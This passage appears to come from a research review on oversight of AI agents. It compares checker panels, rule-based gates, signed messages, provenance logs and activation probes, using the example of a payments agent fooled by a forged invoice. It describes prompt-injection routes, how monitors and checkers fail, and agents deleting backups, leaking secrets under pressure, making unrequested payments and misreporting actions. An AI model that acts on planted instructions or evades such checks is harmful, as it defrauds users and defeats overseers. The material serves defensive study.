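These results do not refute the 3f + 1 bound, because the bound applies when agents can learn the answer only from messages, as a lieutenant learns the commander's order in the generals' problem. An agent with an arithmetic problem can redo the sum and treat its neighbours' answers as hints.

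Two other experiments came closer to the original problem by asking agents to agree on an arbitrary number between 0 and 50. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) ran 600 trials without traitors, and the agents reached a valid agreement in only 41.6%. The success rate was 67.4% for agents using the larger of two models, Qwen3-14B, and 15.8% for those using the smaller. Simply telling the larger model's agents that traitors might exist lowered their success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Most failures, with or without real traitors, were stalemates in which time ran out.

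Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, also saw agents fail to agree in cases where, under classical theory, a reliable method exists. They then added a simple filter from that theory, which removes the highest and lowest proposals before each agent sees them. In one set of ten trials with two traitors among 17 agents, the success rate rose from 10% to 100%. This test favoured the filter, because the traitors pushed towards the extremes that it removes. Still, a few lines of ordinary code produced agreement that instructions to the models had not.

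The payments agent's checkers face both kinds of question. They can add up the lines on an invoice to check that the total is $88,000, but they cannot calculate a supplier's account number. They have to get it from somebody's records, as a lieutenant has to get the order from a messenger.

### How Semantic Quorum Assurance reaches a decision

In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, each checker casts one vote without consulting the others and a program counts the votes, which avoids the stalemates that Berdoz and colleagues observed. The design is for agents that manage cloud infrastructure, and the paper gives the example of an agent that needs to free up disk space. The agent finds a backup folder called "active", takes the name to mean that backups are still being compiled there, and decides to delete the contents. But the folder holds the database's only usable restore points. The agent has permission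 to delete files and the command is valid, so an ordinary access check would allow the deletion.

Under Semantic Quorum Assurance, the agent cannot run the command itself. It submits a proposal that names the files, the operation and the conditions that must still hold afterwards, such as the existence of a working backup. The proposal comes with an evidence record of what the agent observed, what its tools returned and how it explained its decision. The system computes a cryptographic fingerprint of each so that any later change can be detected.

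The system then scores the proposal's risk from 0 to 1. The base risk is the largest of three quantities: how much of the system the change affects multiplied by the level of privilege it needs, how hard it is to reverse, and how sensitive the data are. (The system's operator can scale down the last two.) Taking the largest, and not the average, means that an irreversible deletion counts as risky even if the data are not sensitive. Thin or outdated evidence raises the score further:

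risk = 1 − (1 − base risk) × (1 − uncertainty)

For example, a base risk of 0.5 and a scaled uncertainty of 0.4 give 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. In the experiments, low-risk proposals went to two checkers, medium-risk ones to four and high-risk ones to seven.

A fixed procedure picks the panel. It ranks the available checkers mainly by their record in the relevant field, then by how much variety they would add. It adds them one at a time, skipping any whose past errors correlate too strongly with those of a checker already on the panel. The limit on correlation is stricter for riskier proposals. If the procedure cannot fill the panel within these limits, it rejects the proposal or refers it elsewhere. Because the same inputs always produce the same panel, another component can rerun the procedure and confirm that nobody has substituted a more lenient set of checkers.

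Each checker works alone in a sealed environment, with a read-only copy of the part of the system it needs. Its instructions give it a specialist role, such as security auditor, database administrator or backup reviewer. It votes to approve or reject the proposal, gives reasons and signs the result. The signature covers the fingerprints of the proposal and the evidence, and a number that changes whenever the relevant part of the system changes. An old approval therefore cannot authorise a new proposal, or the same proposal after that part of the system has changed.

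The program multiplies each approval by the checker's weight in that field and by an assurance score, then adds the results. The assurance score comes mostly from the checker's past accuracy, not its stated confidence, which avoids the weakness that Lee and colleagues exposed. Correlation affects only which checkers are on the panel, not how much each vote counts. Suppose each checker has a weight of 1 and the proposal needs a total of 2.5. Three approvals with assurance scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 add up to 2.6, which is enough. But if the fourth checker has a role that the system treats as critical for this kind of change, and it rejects the proposal with high assurance, it vetoes the change. A separate gate carries out approved changes after checking the panel, the signatures and the count.

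Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* that a certified majority verdict records what a group decided but not why, so two groups that approve the same change for incompatible reasons leave identical records. The signed votes in Semantic Quorum Assurance do include reasons, but none of its conditions for approval compares them. Three checkers could approve a deletion because each wrongly assumes that a different backup exists.

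### The results on 500 scenarios

The test set contained 500 proposed changes: 310 safe, 150 unsafe and 40 ambiguous. The researchers used 100 to set the weights, assurance scores and correlation estimates. They took the main results from the other 400, leaving out the ambiguous ones. They tested each remaining change five times, which gave 600 trials with unsafe changes and 1,250 with safe ones.

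| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| Proposing agent checks itself | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Mixed panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The mixed panel approved about 2 of the 600 unsafe proposals, compared with 111 for the self-check and 126 for the panel of one model. The last two figures are too close to show that either method was better. The mixed panel's median decision time ranged from 1.45 seconds for low-risk proposals to 4.12 seconds for high-risk ones, and its average cost ranged from about half a cent to eight cents.

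If these rates carried over to the payments agent, with 10 compromised actions among 1,000 a day, the mixed panel would miss about one compromised action a month. It would also reject about 31 legitimate actions a day, at a total cost of between $5 and $80. But the paper excludes financial transactions, so these figures only give a sense of scale.

To find out which parts of the design mattered, the researchers changed one at a time.

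| Change to the design | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| All votes count equally, whatever the assurance | 2.1% | 5.8% |
| No vetoes | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| No diversity requirement | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| General instructions in place of specialist roles | 14.8% | 15.1% |
| One model family | 21.0% | 6.8% |

When the checkers had general instructions instead of specialist roles, the mixed panel approved almost as many unsafe changes as the self-check and rejected far more safe ones. This weakens the view that different models are what matters. Telling each checker what to look for seems to have mattered nearly as much as choosing different models, and a company could give those instructions to several sessions of one model.

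It is also odd that dropping the diversity requirement did less harm than using one model family or general instructions. This is probably because the pool of checkers was still varied, so panels were often mixed even without the requirement.

### Whether the gain came from diversity

The single-model panel used a compact, fast model. The mixed panel could draw on that model, one specialised in code, and two leading general-purpose models from different providers. The panels behind the 21.0% and 0.3% figures therefore differ both in how much the checkers' errors overlap and in how good the checkers are. In PromptArmor's results, small models missed far more injected instructions than large ones, which suggests that ability alone could make a large difference.

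A stress test in the same paper helps separate the two by simulating votes in which the checkers' errors have a chosen correlation r, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical).

| Error correlation r | Unsafe changes approved by the mixed panel | Unsafe changes approved by the panel of one model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| 0.25 | 0.4% | 8.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 13.6% |
| 0.75 | 2.6% | 18.8% |
| 1 | 8.4% | 21.0% |

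At full correlation, the mixed panel's rate rises to 8.4%, from 0.3% in the main experiment, so the design depends heavily on its members making different mistakes. But 8.4% is still much lower than the other panel's 21.0%. Both panels have the same correlation in this comparison, so the remaining difference must come from something else, such as more capable models, vetoes or better instructions.

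The panel of one model scored 21.0% in the main experiment too, which suggests that its members made nearly identical mistakes and gained nothing from voting. The mixed panel's 0.3% falls between the rows for correlations of 0 and 0.25. Switching to the mixed panel at full correlation lowers the 21.0% by 12.6 percentage points, and then reducing the correlation to 0.25 lowers it by another 8.0. In the opposite order, reducing the correlation removes 12.3 points and switching panels removes 8.3. Both changes matter, but the data do not show which matters more.

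The experiment also did not test one leading model in a fresh context, or a panel of copies of that model in specialist roles. Those comparisons would best test the first view, that a separate context is enough. The only single checker was the proposing agent reviewing its own proposal, and Khullar and colleagues found that models judge their own actions too favourably when they do this. The 8.4% may be a rough guide to how well a single strong checker would do, because a panel whose members all make the same mistakes performs about as well as one of its better members. If so, a strong checker in a fresh context would more than halve the self-check's 18.5%, and the mixed panel would still do far better.

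The choice of scenarios probably also made the mixed panel look better than it is. The scenarios came from twelve families of templates covering tasks such as pruning backups, changing permissions and rotating passwords, and the researchers set the weights using scenarios from the same collection. The specialist roles also closely matched the hazards. For example, some templates involved deleting the only working backup, and the panel could include a backup reviewer. A real company would not always have a specialist for whatever goes wrong. The main results also exclude the ambiguous cases, in which a cautious checker should ask for more information, and a company might see many of them.

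*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) controlled for ability more carefully, comparing majority votes by unusually diverse groups of models with votes by other groups of similar ability. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, but at most 4.3 fewer per 100 questions. The largest reduction came on a very hard test, where the diverse groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 undecided and gave slightly fewer correct answers. This trade-off might suit a company that can refer undecided payments to a person.

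*AURA-Eval* (2026) tested panels of models on a task closer to checking agents. Five models judged how agents handled risky situations, and the paper compared all ten possible three-judge panels on 243 cases. The two most accurate panels each had judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while panels with two judges from one developer ranked lower. The judges' ability may again explain part of the difference, since one of the lower-ranked panels had GPT-4o, a much older model, in place of Claude Opus 4.6.

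A panel of models can be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The vote did worse because models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. A company that knows which checker is best for its payments might do better using that one alone.

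It is often unclear beforehand which model is the better checker, and a mixed panel then protects against relying on the wrong one. In *Viva La Vida* (2026), a system searching for mathematical proofs had verifiers based on Gemini and GPT models review its attempts. In three of twelve reviews, the Gemini verifier approved a claimed solution to an open problem that the GPT verifier rejected. A system that relied on Gemini alone would have announced a solution three times. GPT alone would have blocked all three, so the advantage of the panel was that nobody had to know beforehand which verifier was too lenient.

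The protection from voting is only as good as the estimate of how much the models' errors overlap. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that coming from different vendors is weak evidence that models are independent, since vendors train on overlapping public text and sometimes build on the same base models. It recommends measuring the correlation between the models' errors directly, and measuring it again whenever a model changes, because an update might make two previously different checkers too similar.

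## The view that the checker must work by a different method

Some researchers think the members of a mixed panel are too alike, whoever built them, because they are all language models reading text. A line planted in an invoice reaches every model that reads it. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* lists this among the threats to its own panel, because the checkers have to read evidence that an attacker may have written. A program that compares two account numbers can also be wrong, for example if the company's records are out of date, but no wording in the invoice can make it treat two different numbers as a match.

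On this view, a checker should use a different method from the agent it checks, different evidence, or preferably both. The main candidates are fixed rules, signed records of who sent what, and probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its words.

### Rules that an email cannot argue with

In *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening*, ElBendary (2026) builds a system around deterministic checks, which apply fixed rules and always give the same answer for the same input. Each operation, such as drafting a payment, has a written contract that lists the required inputs, the conditions that must hold before and after the operation, and the cases in which a person must step in. An actor agent proposes how to carry out the operation, and a verifier checks the proposal against the contract. The actor then does the work, and the verifier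 checks the result and the logs. No agent may hold both roles, which prevents agents from approving their own work.

Each contract has its own verifier, so an attacker who takes over the verifier for payments does not also control the one for new suppliers. The verifier receives the contract from outside and computes the contract's hash, a cryptographic fingerprint of the text. If this differs from the hash registered for that verifier, the system calls in a person, because somebody may have substituted a more lenient contract. Even a legitimate change to the payment limit requires rebuilding the verifier.

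The design also tries to stop a compromise from lasting. An agent loses its working memory after each run, so one forged invoice should not affect how it handles the next one. To keep anything for later, the agent has to submit the plan it followed, and the verifier accepts the plan only if it matches the logs. This would catch an agent that misreports what it did, but not one that followed an attacker's plan and reported it accurately. ElBendary relies on the other checks to catch the second kind.

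The architecture's central distinction is between structural integrity and meaning. Rules can verify that the contract is the right one, every field has the right form, the memory was reset and no step is missing, but they cannot determine whether a message is harmful or a decision makes sense in context. ElBendary leaves those questions to a separate layer of language models and classifiers, and says the architecture guarantees nothing about how well that layer works.

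In ElBendary's example, a candidate hides an instruction in a résumé telling the screening agent to ignore the job criteria. The contract allows the agent to score only skills, experience and certifications, and the verifier rejects an evaluation that uses anything else. But if the hidden text makes the agent overstate the candidate's experience, the evaluation could have the right form and still be wrong. The case study is a walkthrough that argues from the design's assumptions, including tamper-proof logs. ElBendary leaves measurement to future work, so there is no defence rate to compare with those of the mixed panels.

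### A rule-based gate on a banking agent

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tests a simpler design, in which a rule-based gate sits between the agent and its tools. A language model turns a written policy into rules before the agent starts work. An ordinary program then repairs or discards defective rules, and the remaining rules determine which of the agent's actions can go ahead. The gate relies on what the user wrote and what the tools returned, not on the agent's own claims.

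They tested it on the banking part of AgentDojo, the benchmark also used for PromptArmor. The policy produced three rules:

- Send money only to accounts that the user named or that appear in the transaction history.
- Accept a new password only from the account holder.
- Change nothing that the user did not ask to change.

Attacks succeeded in 46.5% of 288 trials without the gate and in none with it. The agent still tried to carry out the attacker's planted instructions in 122 of the trials, but the gate blocked every attempt.

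Three rules were enough for nine attack goals because seven of the nine depended on who would receive the money. An attacker can phrase a request in endless ways, but the money still has to go to the attacker's account. This is probably the best argument for checking by rule. It applies directly to the invoice fraud, where the new account number exposes the fraud however convincing the email is.

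With no attack under way, the agent completed 70.8% of its tasks with the gate and 79.2% without it. There were only 16 different tasks, so the true drop could be anywhere from nothing to about 21 percentage points. In two runs the gate stopped the agent from paying a genuine bill because the account number appeared only in the bill itself. A payments agent would have this problem with every new supplier. Someone would have to approve the account first, and the company would want its list to contain only payees it had approved, not everyone in its transaction history, since anyone can get into that history by sending money.

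The language model that writes the rules reads the company's policy before the agent has opened any email, so an attacker's text can't influence it the way it can influence the agent. The model can still make mistakes. It turned the instruction to authenticate the user before any action into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that did the authenticating. For an airline policy, 37% of the candidate rules had structural defects of this general kind, so the program that checks the rules is important.

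### Rules compared with a language model on the same decisions

Yu and colleagues also compared the gate with a language model that read the conversation before each change. On airline tasks, task success did not differ significantly between the two. The model made the average run 74% longer, while the gate took only microseconds to reach a decision. When they replaced the model with one that a company could run on its own machines, the share of tasks the agent completed in all five attempts fell to 16%, compared with 32% with the gate.

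In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison by giving both kinds of checker the same information about the same decisions. In their system, one agent reads a user's request and writes each requirement as an exact quotation from the request plus a formula, such as a limit on the sum of two settings. It passes the requirements to other agents, which work out a decision together. A program then tests the decision against the formulas.

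Of 61 decisions that broke a requirement, the program caught 78.7% and a language model caught 59.0%. The program also raised far fewer false alarms. But the language model was Qwen3-8B, which is small and so probably a weak checker. A comparison with a somewhat larger model covered only four decisions, and the two checkers did equally well on them. These results are therefore weak evidence of how rules would compare with a leading model.

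The program tests a formula perfectly, but a language model wrote the formula, and the program's misses seem to come from errors in it. When Chen and colleagues supplied the correct requirements themselves, the program caught every decision that broke one.

### Signed messages and where their protection starts

A rule is only useful if the information it works on is genuine. Agents often send each other plain text, and the receiver may be unable to tell a real message from another agent apart from an attacker's imitation. Digital signatures address this in the same way as the generals' signed orders. The sender uses a private key to compute a tag from the message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the tag was made with the private key and that the message has not changed since.

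Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested signatures in a system of six agents that analyse financial documents. One coordinates the work, one retrieves company filings, and the others run calculations, analyse the results, check compliance and write the output. Every message between them carried a signature and a provenance record naming the agent it came from, the task that produced it and all earlier contributors. Agents quarantined any message without a valid signature.

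Paul and Nandy tried 14 routes of attack with 50 texts each on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They reported the highest success rate among the three models.

| Where the planted instruction enters | Attacks that succeed with instructions to the agents only | With signing added | With all four defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's input | 19% | 19% | 3.8% |
| Results from tools, such as documents | 43% | 43% | 4.6% |
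| Messages between agents | 31% | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| Manipulation of the coordinator | 28% | 18% | 3.4% |

Signing cut attacks through messages between agents from 31% to 2.8%, and added only about 3 milliseconds per message. It did nothing about instructions that arrive in a document or an email, which is how the forged invoice reaches the payments agent. The other three defences were a filter at each agent's boundary, tool permissions limited to each agent's role, and a monitor for unusual patterns of communication. (The paper puts the success rate with all four at 4.2% overall. Its own figures for the four categories average 3.2%.)

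The 2.8% may also depend on how the tests delivered the attacks. Paul and Nandy explain that planted instructions cannot forge a signature. That is true of a message an outsider slips into the channel, but a compromised agent has its own key and can sign whatever it writes. The tests also used one small system, models that are now old, and a fixed set of texts, and Paul and Nandy expect an attacker who adapts to do better.

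Chen and colleagues measured what signing protects and at what point that protection begins. In their first test, a relay altered a requirement on its way between agents. Without a signature, the system then made a decision that broke the user's requirements in 79.2% of runs, because the program checked the decision against the altered formula. With a signature, this never happened, because the system detected the change and stopped. An attacker who controlled the relay could therefore still halt the work by altering requirements.

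They then planted one line of text where the first agent would read it, before anything was signed. The share of runs ending in a decision that broke the user's requirements rose from 14.6% to 37.5% with Qwen3-8B, from 11.1% to 63.9% with gpt-oss-20b, and from 16.7% to 97.2% with gemma-4-12b. In each of these cases the requirements were already corrupt when the system signed them, so the signature was valid. Extra checks before signing blocked all of these attacks, but they also refused between 11.1% and 45.8% of honest requests, and their word lists came from the same templates as the attacks.

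Signatures are still useful because they establish which agent introduced a false claim and rule out later tampering, but many systems lack even this protection. According to Chen and colleagues, A2A, a standard for communication between agents from different vendors, allows signatures on the cards that describe each agent but has no equivalent protection for messages.

### A signed log of what the agent did

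Gupta's Verifiability-First design signs actions instead of messages. Each receipt in its provenance log records which tool the agent called and when, with hashes of the input and output. A trusted component, the Verifier Stack, signs the receipt with its own key and rejects any call that bypasses this step, so the payments agent could not send money without logging the transfer. The receipt holds only a hash of the request, so an auditor would still need the original to see which account received the money, but could check it against the hash to confirm that it is genuine.

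The Audit Agents judge these records by several methods. Fixed rules check for forbidden tools and exceeded limits. A small classifier, trained on examples of good and bad behaviour, checks for subtler changes, and a language model compares the agent's actions and explanations with its stated goals. The system combines the results into one score. Gupta chose this mixture to reduce shared blind spots.

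A low score, or an action that exceeds a preset limit on cost or time, can trigger a challenge that requires the agent to explain itself. Checking the explanation against the receipts could expose an agent that lies about what it did. But an agent that has been fooled has no need to lie: the payments agent could truthfully answer that it paid the account shown on the invoice, and its answer would match the receipts.

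Gupta's tests suggest that the records (receipts) matter more than the questioning (the challenge). Detection took an average of 13.4 seconds longer without the receipts and 7.1 seconds longer without the challenge. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the paper's text and tables give different detection times and different false alarm rates (under 7% and 9%).

### Reading the agent's internal activity

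Rules and signatures cover what an agent does and receives, while probes offer evidence from inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. It learns the weights from examples where the model's later behavior is already known.

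*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) tested whether a probe could predict that an agent was about to give in to another agent. The target agent held a secret, such as an access code, and had orders never to share it. A second agent asked for it as a colleague might, for up to 20 rounds. The test used six workplace scenarios, and the targets ran on Qwen3-32B or gpt-oss-20b. The target often refused several times before giving in.

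The probe read the target's activations just before the target wrote each response. Raghav set the threshold so that the probe flagged 5% of responses in conversations where nobody asked for the secret. In new conversations with Qwen3-32B, it caught 31 of 38 leaks (82%) and flagged 5.5% of responses in conversations where the target never leaked the secret. A language model that read the same conversations without training on the task caught 10 of the 38 (26%), with a similar false alarm rate. On gpt-oss-20b, a probe that read the model's activations during its private reasoning reached an AUROC of 0.91 and caught 14 of 26 leaks.

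Another of Raghav's comparisons undercuts this apparent evidence for the third view. A text classifier that only counted words, trained on the same examples as the probe, had an AUROC of 0.96 on Qwen3-32B, compared with 0.98 for the probe and 0.75 for the untrained language model. Most of the probe's advantage therefore came from training on labelled examples, and only a little, if any, from looking inside the model. That is good news for companies that rent their model from a provider, because they usually can't read its activations.

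The warning also comes late, because in scenarios that were not in its training data, the probe did well only at predicting whether the next response would contain the secret.

| Question put to the probe | AUROC, Qwen3-32B | AUROC, gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Will this response leak the secret? | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Will the one after it? | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Will the agent leak it in this round or the next? | 0.67 | 0.64 |
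| Will it ever leak it? | 0.53 | 0.61 |

The probe seems to detect whether the agent is about to disclose something more than whether the disclosure is forbidden. When the agent had just read the secret, the probe flagged nearly every disclosure, including those the rules allowed. A similar probe on the payments agent might learn to recognise that a payment is coming, but not whether it is going to a supplier or a fraudster.

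Only 24% of the flagged responses were real leaks. That may be acceptable if each flag sends one response for review, but stopping the agent at every flag would have cut off 59% of the conversations in which it never gave in. With the threshold set to stop only one in twenty of those conversations, the probe caught 10 of the 38 conversations with leaks. Requiring a text checker to agree before stopping the agent lowered that to 9. Because a second check on the same input added so little, Raghav recommends sending flagged responses to a reviewer with different information.

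All six scenarios followed one template, with one agent asking and one refusing. Every secret was an exact string, so a simple text filter could have caught every leak. Raghav leaves open whether the results would hold for reworded secrets, where a probe would be most useful.

### Harm that depends on circumstances

Defenders of mixed panels reasonably reply that rules miss harm that depends on circumstances. In the tests reported in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, a rule engine approved 34.7% of unsafe changes because it checked the fields of each request but not the circumstances that made it dangerous, such as a backup being the only working one.

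The banking gate had the same weakness, even though the attacker's measured success rate was zero. In 8 of the 288 trials, a planted instruction led the agent to send money without the user's request to somebody already in the transaction history. The rules allow that, and the benchmark did not count it as a success because the attacker's goal was not met. With a different model as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 trials. In one of them, the user had only asked a question, and the agent made four payments of $10,000 each. A person would see at once that something was wrong, but every payment satisfied the rule about recipients.

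The usual answer is to use both rules and a language model. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) checked an agent's tool calls against 170 rules and sent whatever the rules did not block to a language model, DeepSeek-V3. The stricter verdict counted. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) took correct runs by agents working with patient records and inserted one error into each, such as a dose ten times too high or a skipped laboratory test. A rule-based checker and a panel of six language models then looked for 416 such errors.

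The last column of the table multiplies the two separate miss rates, to show what independent errors would give.

| Test | Rules miss | Language model or panel misses | Both miss | Both would miss if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, 300 actions | 5.4% | 2.3% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Yang, 630 actions | 6.4% | 1.7% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Ghafouri, 416 errors | 29% | 13% | 3% | 3.8% |

Ghafouri's result is close to what we would expect if the checks missed actions independently, and Yang's results are somewhat worse. In Yang's larger test, the rules missed 22 of 344 dangerous actions and the model missed 6. Only one action got past both, so chance could easily explain the gap.

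This is a much better outcome than in Gosmar and Dahl's test, where the fixed patterns caught nothing that the Gemma model had missed, probably because they searched for suspicious wording in the same messages the model was reading. Yang's rules instead examine the command the agent is about to run, and Ghafouri's can use the full patient record. So a rule that only searches for keywords may not really be a different method. It can also perform poorly, as in Yang's smaller test, where a basic list of 50 patterns missed 88.4% of the dangerous actions.

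Both experiments probably overstate how well the rules work. Yang added rules after seeing cases from the larger test that the earlier rules had missed. Ghafouri inserted errors of eight known types. Ghafouri also used the rule-based checker to select the correct runs, so the experiment can't show how often that checker would flag honest work.

Ghafouri also found that the language models' accuracy depended heavily on the evidence they saw. When they saw the agent's actions but not the record system's responses, they flagged 39% of correct runs. Adding the responses cut this to 7% and helped them catch more errors. Adding the agent's own reasoning did not improve overall performance and made them worse at noticing when the agent had misreported a value. Anthropic's classifier for auto mode also did worse when it could read the agent's prose, although tool results contributed to the problem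 in that case.

Layering produces more false alarms, because either layer can raise one. In Yang's smaller test, they rose from 2.3% of safe actions to 9.0%. For a payments agent with 1,000 actions a day, 10 of them compromised, false alarms would rise from about 23 a day to 89, while missed attacks would fall from roughly one every two days to one every twelve days. Many of the extra alarms arose because the model flagged routine commands, such as copying files to a test server, when it lacked information about the company's practices. In a small trial, Yang consulted the model only when the rules were inconclusive, which kept about 80% of the reduction in misses with about 30% of the extra false alarms.

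In Yang's system, the model can block an action that the rules allow, but it cannot release one that they have blocked. If it could, an attacker would again need only to convince a language model, and a well-written email about the supplier's new bank might be enough. The drawback is that when a supplier really has changed banks, neither the rules nor the model can let the payment through, so a person has to confirm the new account.

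## How often different models make the same mistake

A mixed panel is worth using only if models from different developers make different mistakes. In the 1980s, software engineers asked whether programs written by different people also contain different mistakes, and researchers have since repeated their best-known experiment with AI.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification. A computer runs all the versions on each input and uses the majority output. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a million. The Airbus A310 used a two-version design to control its slats and flaps.

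Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two universities, in Virginia and California, to each write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

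Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the number expected if failures were independent (about 126). The excess was about 100 standard deviations, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Programmers who studied at different universities still made some of the same mistakes. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one California program failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably not have shared any.

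Many of the shared faults were subtle. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people go wrong in the same places. Testing may also remove the one-off mistakes and leave the common ones. Similarly, if a company picks its checkers by their scores on a standard test, all of them would catch the easy attacks, but they could miss the same hard ones.

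Knight and Leveson answered critics of the result in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, where they accused some supporters of N-version programming of misdescribing the work. They had tested only one small program, and concluded that voting may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that it is useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). Of the resulting programs, 48 passed all 200 tests. Two or more failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many made the same geometrical mistake of using the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

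Voting still cut the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. However, one very bad program accounts for more than half of the single-program average, so much of the improvement came from outvoting it. Voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the theoretical benefit of majority voting remains when solutions share failures, in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming problems. Majority voting among five solutions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five solutions came from one model, voting gave only 24% of the possible gain. Prompting for a solution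 differently had almost no effect on which tests the solution failed.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice answers from more than 350 models on two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

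Models from the same company agreed more often, but accuracy was a stronger predictor of agreement. On HELM, sharing a developer raised the agreement rate by about 2 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. A company that takes the best model from each developer may therefore get less variety than it hopes.

Models from different companies can also give the same wrong answers. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

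Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite pattern for accuracy, with their stronger models failing in more distinctive ways. The studies may conflict partly because they measured different things. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer, whereas Nogueira and colleagues measured how often two programs fail the same tests. The second measure matters more for the payments agent because its checkers can only allow or block a payment, so two checkers that are both wrong always agree. The 60% figure is therefore little help in estimating r, the correlation that determines how many attacks get past both checkers.

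Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied what happens when one model judges another that makes similar mistakes. Their measure of similarity, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), allows for the fact that two accurate models often agree simply because both are right:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

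A score of 0 means the models agree as often as two independent models of the same accuracy would. Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 64% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on another 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3%. If they agree on 75%, their score is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. CAPA also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, so it does not treat a near-tie as a firm choice.

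Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers to hard questions, using only their own knowledge. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%.

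The likely explanation is that a judge accepts mistakes it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated weaker models for this reason, especially models from the judge's own developer. Judges also underrated stronger models, because they marked correct answers as wrong when they didn't know the answers themselves. In a checker, overrating would lead to missed compromises, and underrating would lead to false alarms.

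### Nine judges and about two votes

The effective number of votes shows how much a panel loses through shared errors. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, it is:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The formula comes from scoring each judge 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, then averaging the scores across the panel. If the judges are independent and equally accurate, the variance of the average is one judge's variance divided by k. Correlation between their errors multiplies this by 1 + (k − 1)r. The formula gives the size of the smaller independent panel whose average would have the same variance. That size is k if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

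In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority verdict of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes.

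Adding more judges of the same kind would barely help. As the panel grows, the effective number of votes approaches 1/r, or about 2.6 here. Five judges provide nearly two effective votes, and 18 would provide only 2.35. Halving the correlation would help more than adding any number of judges, since it would give the original nine about 3.5 effective votes.

Kohli also estimated how accurate the majority would have been if the same judges had made their errors independently. The table includes three further tests: another set of sentence pairs, a choice between two explanations, and a choice between two chatbot answers.

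| Test | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main test | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Explanations | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
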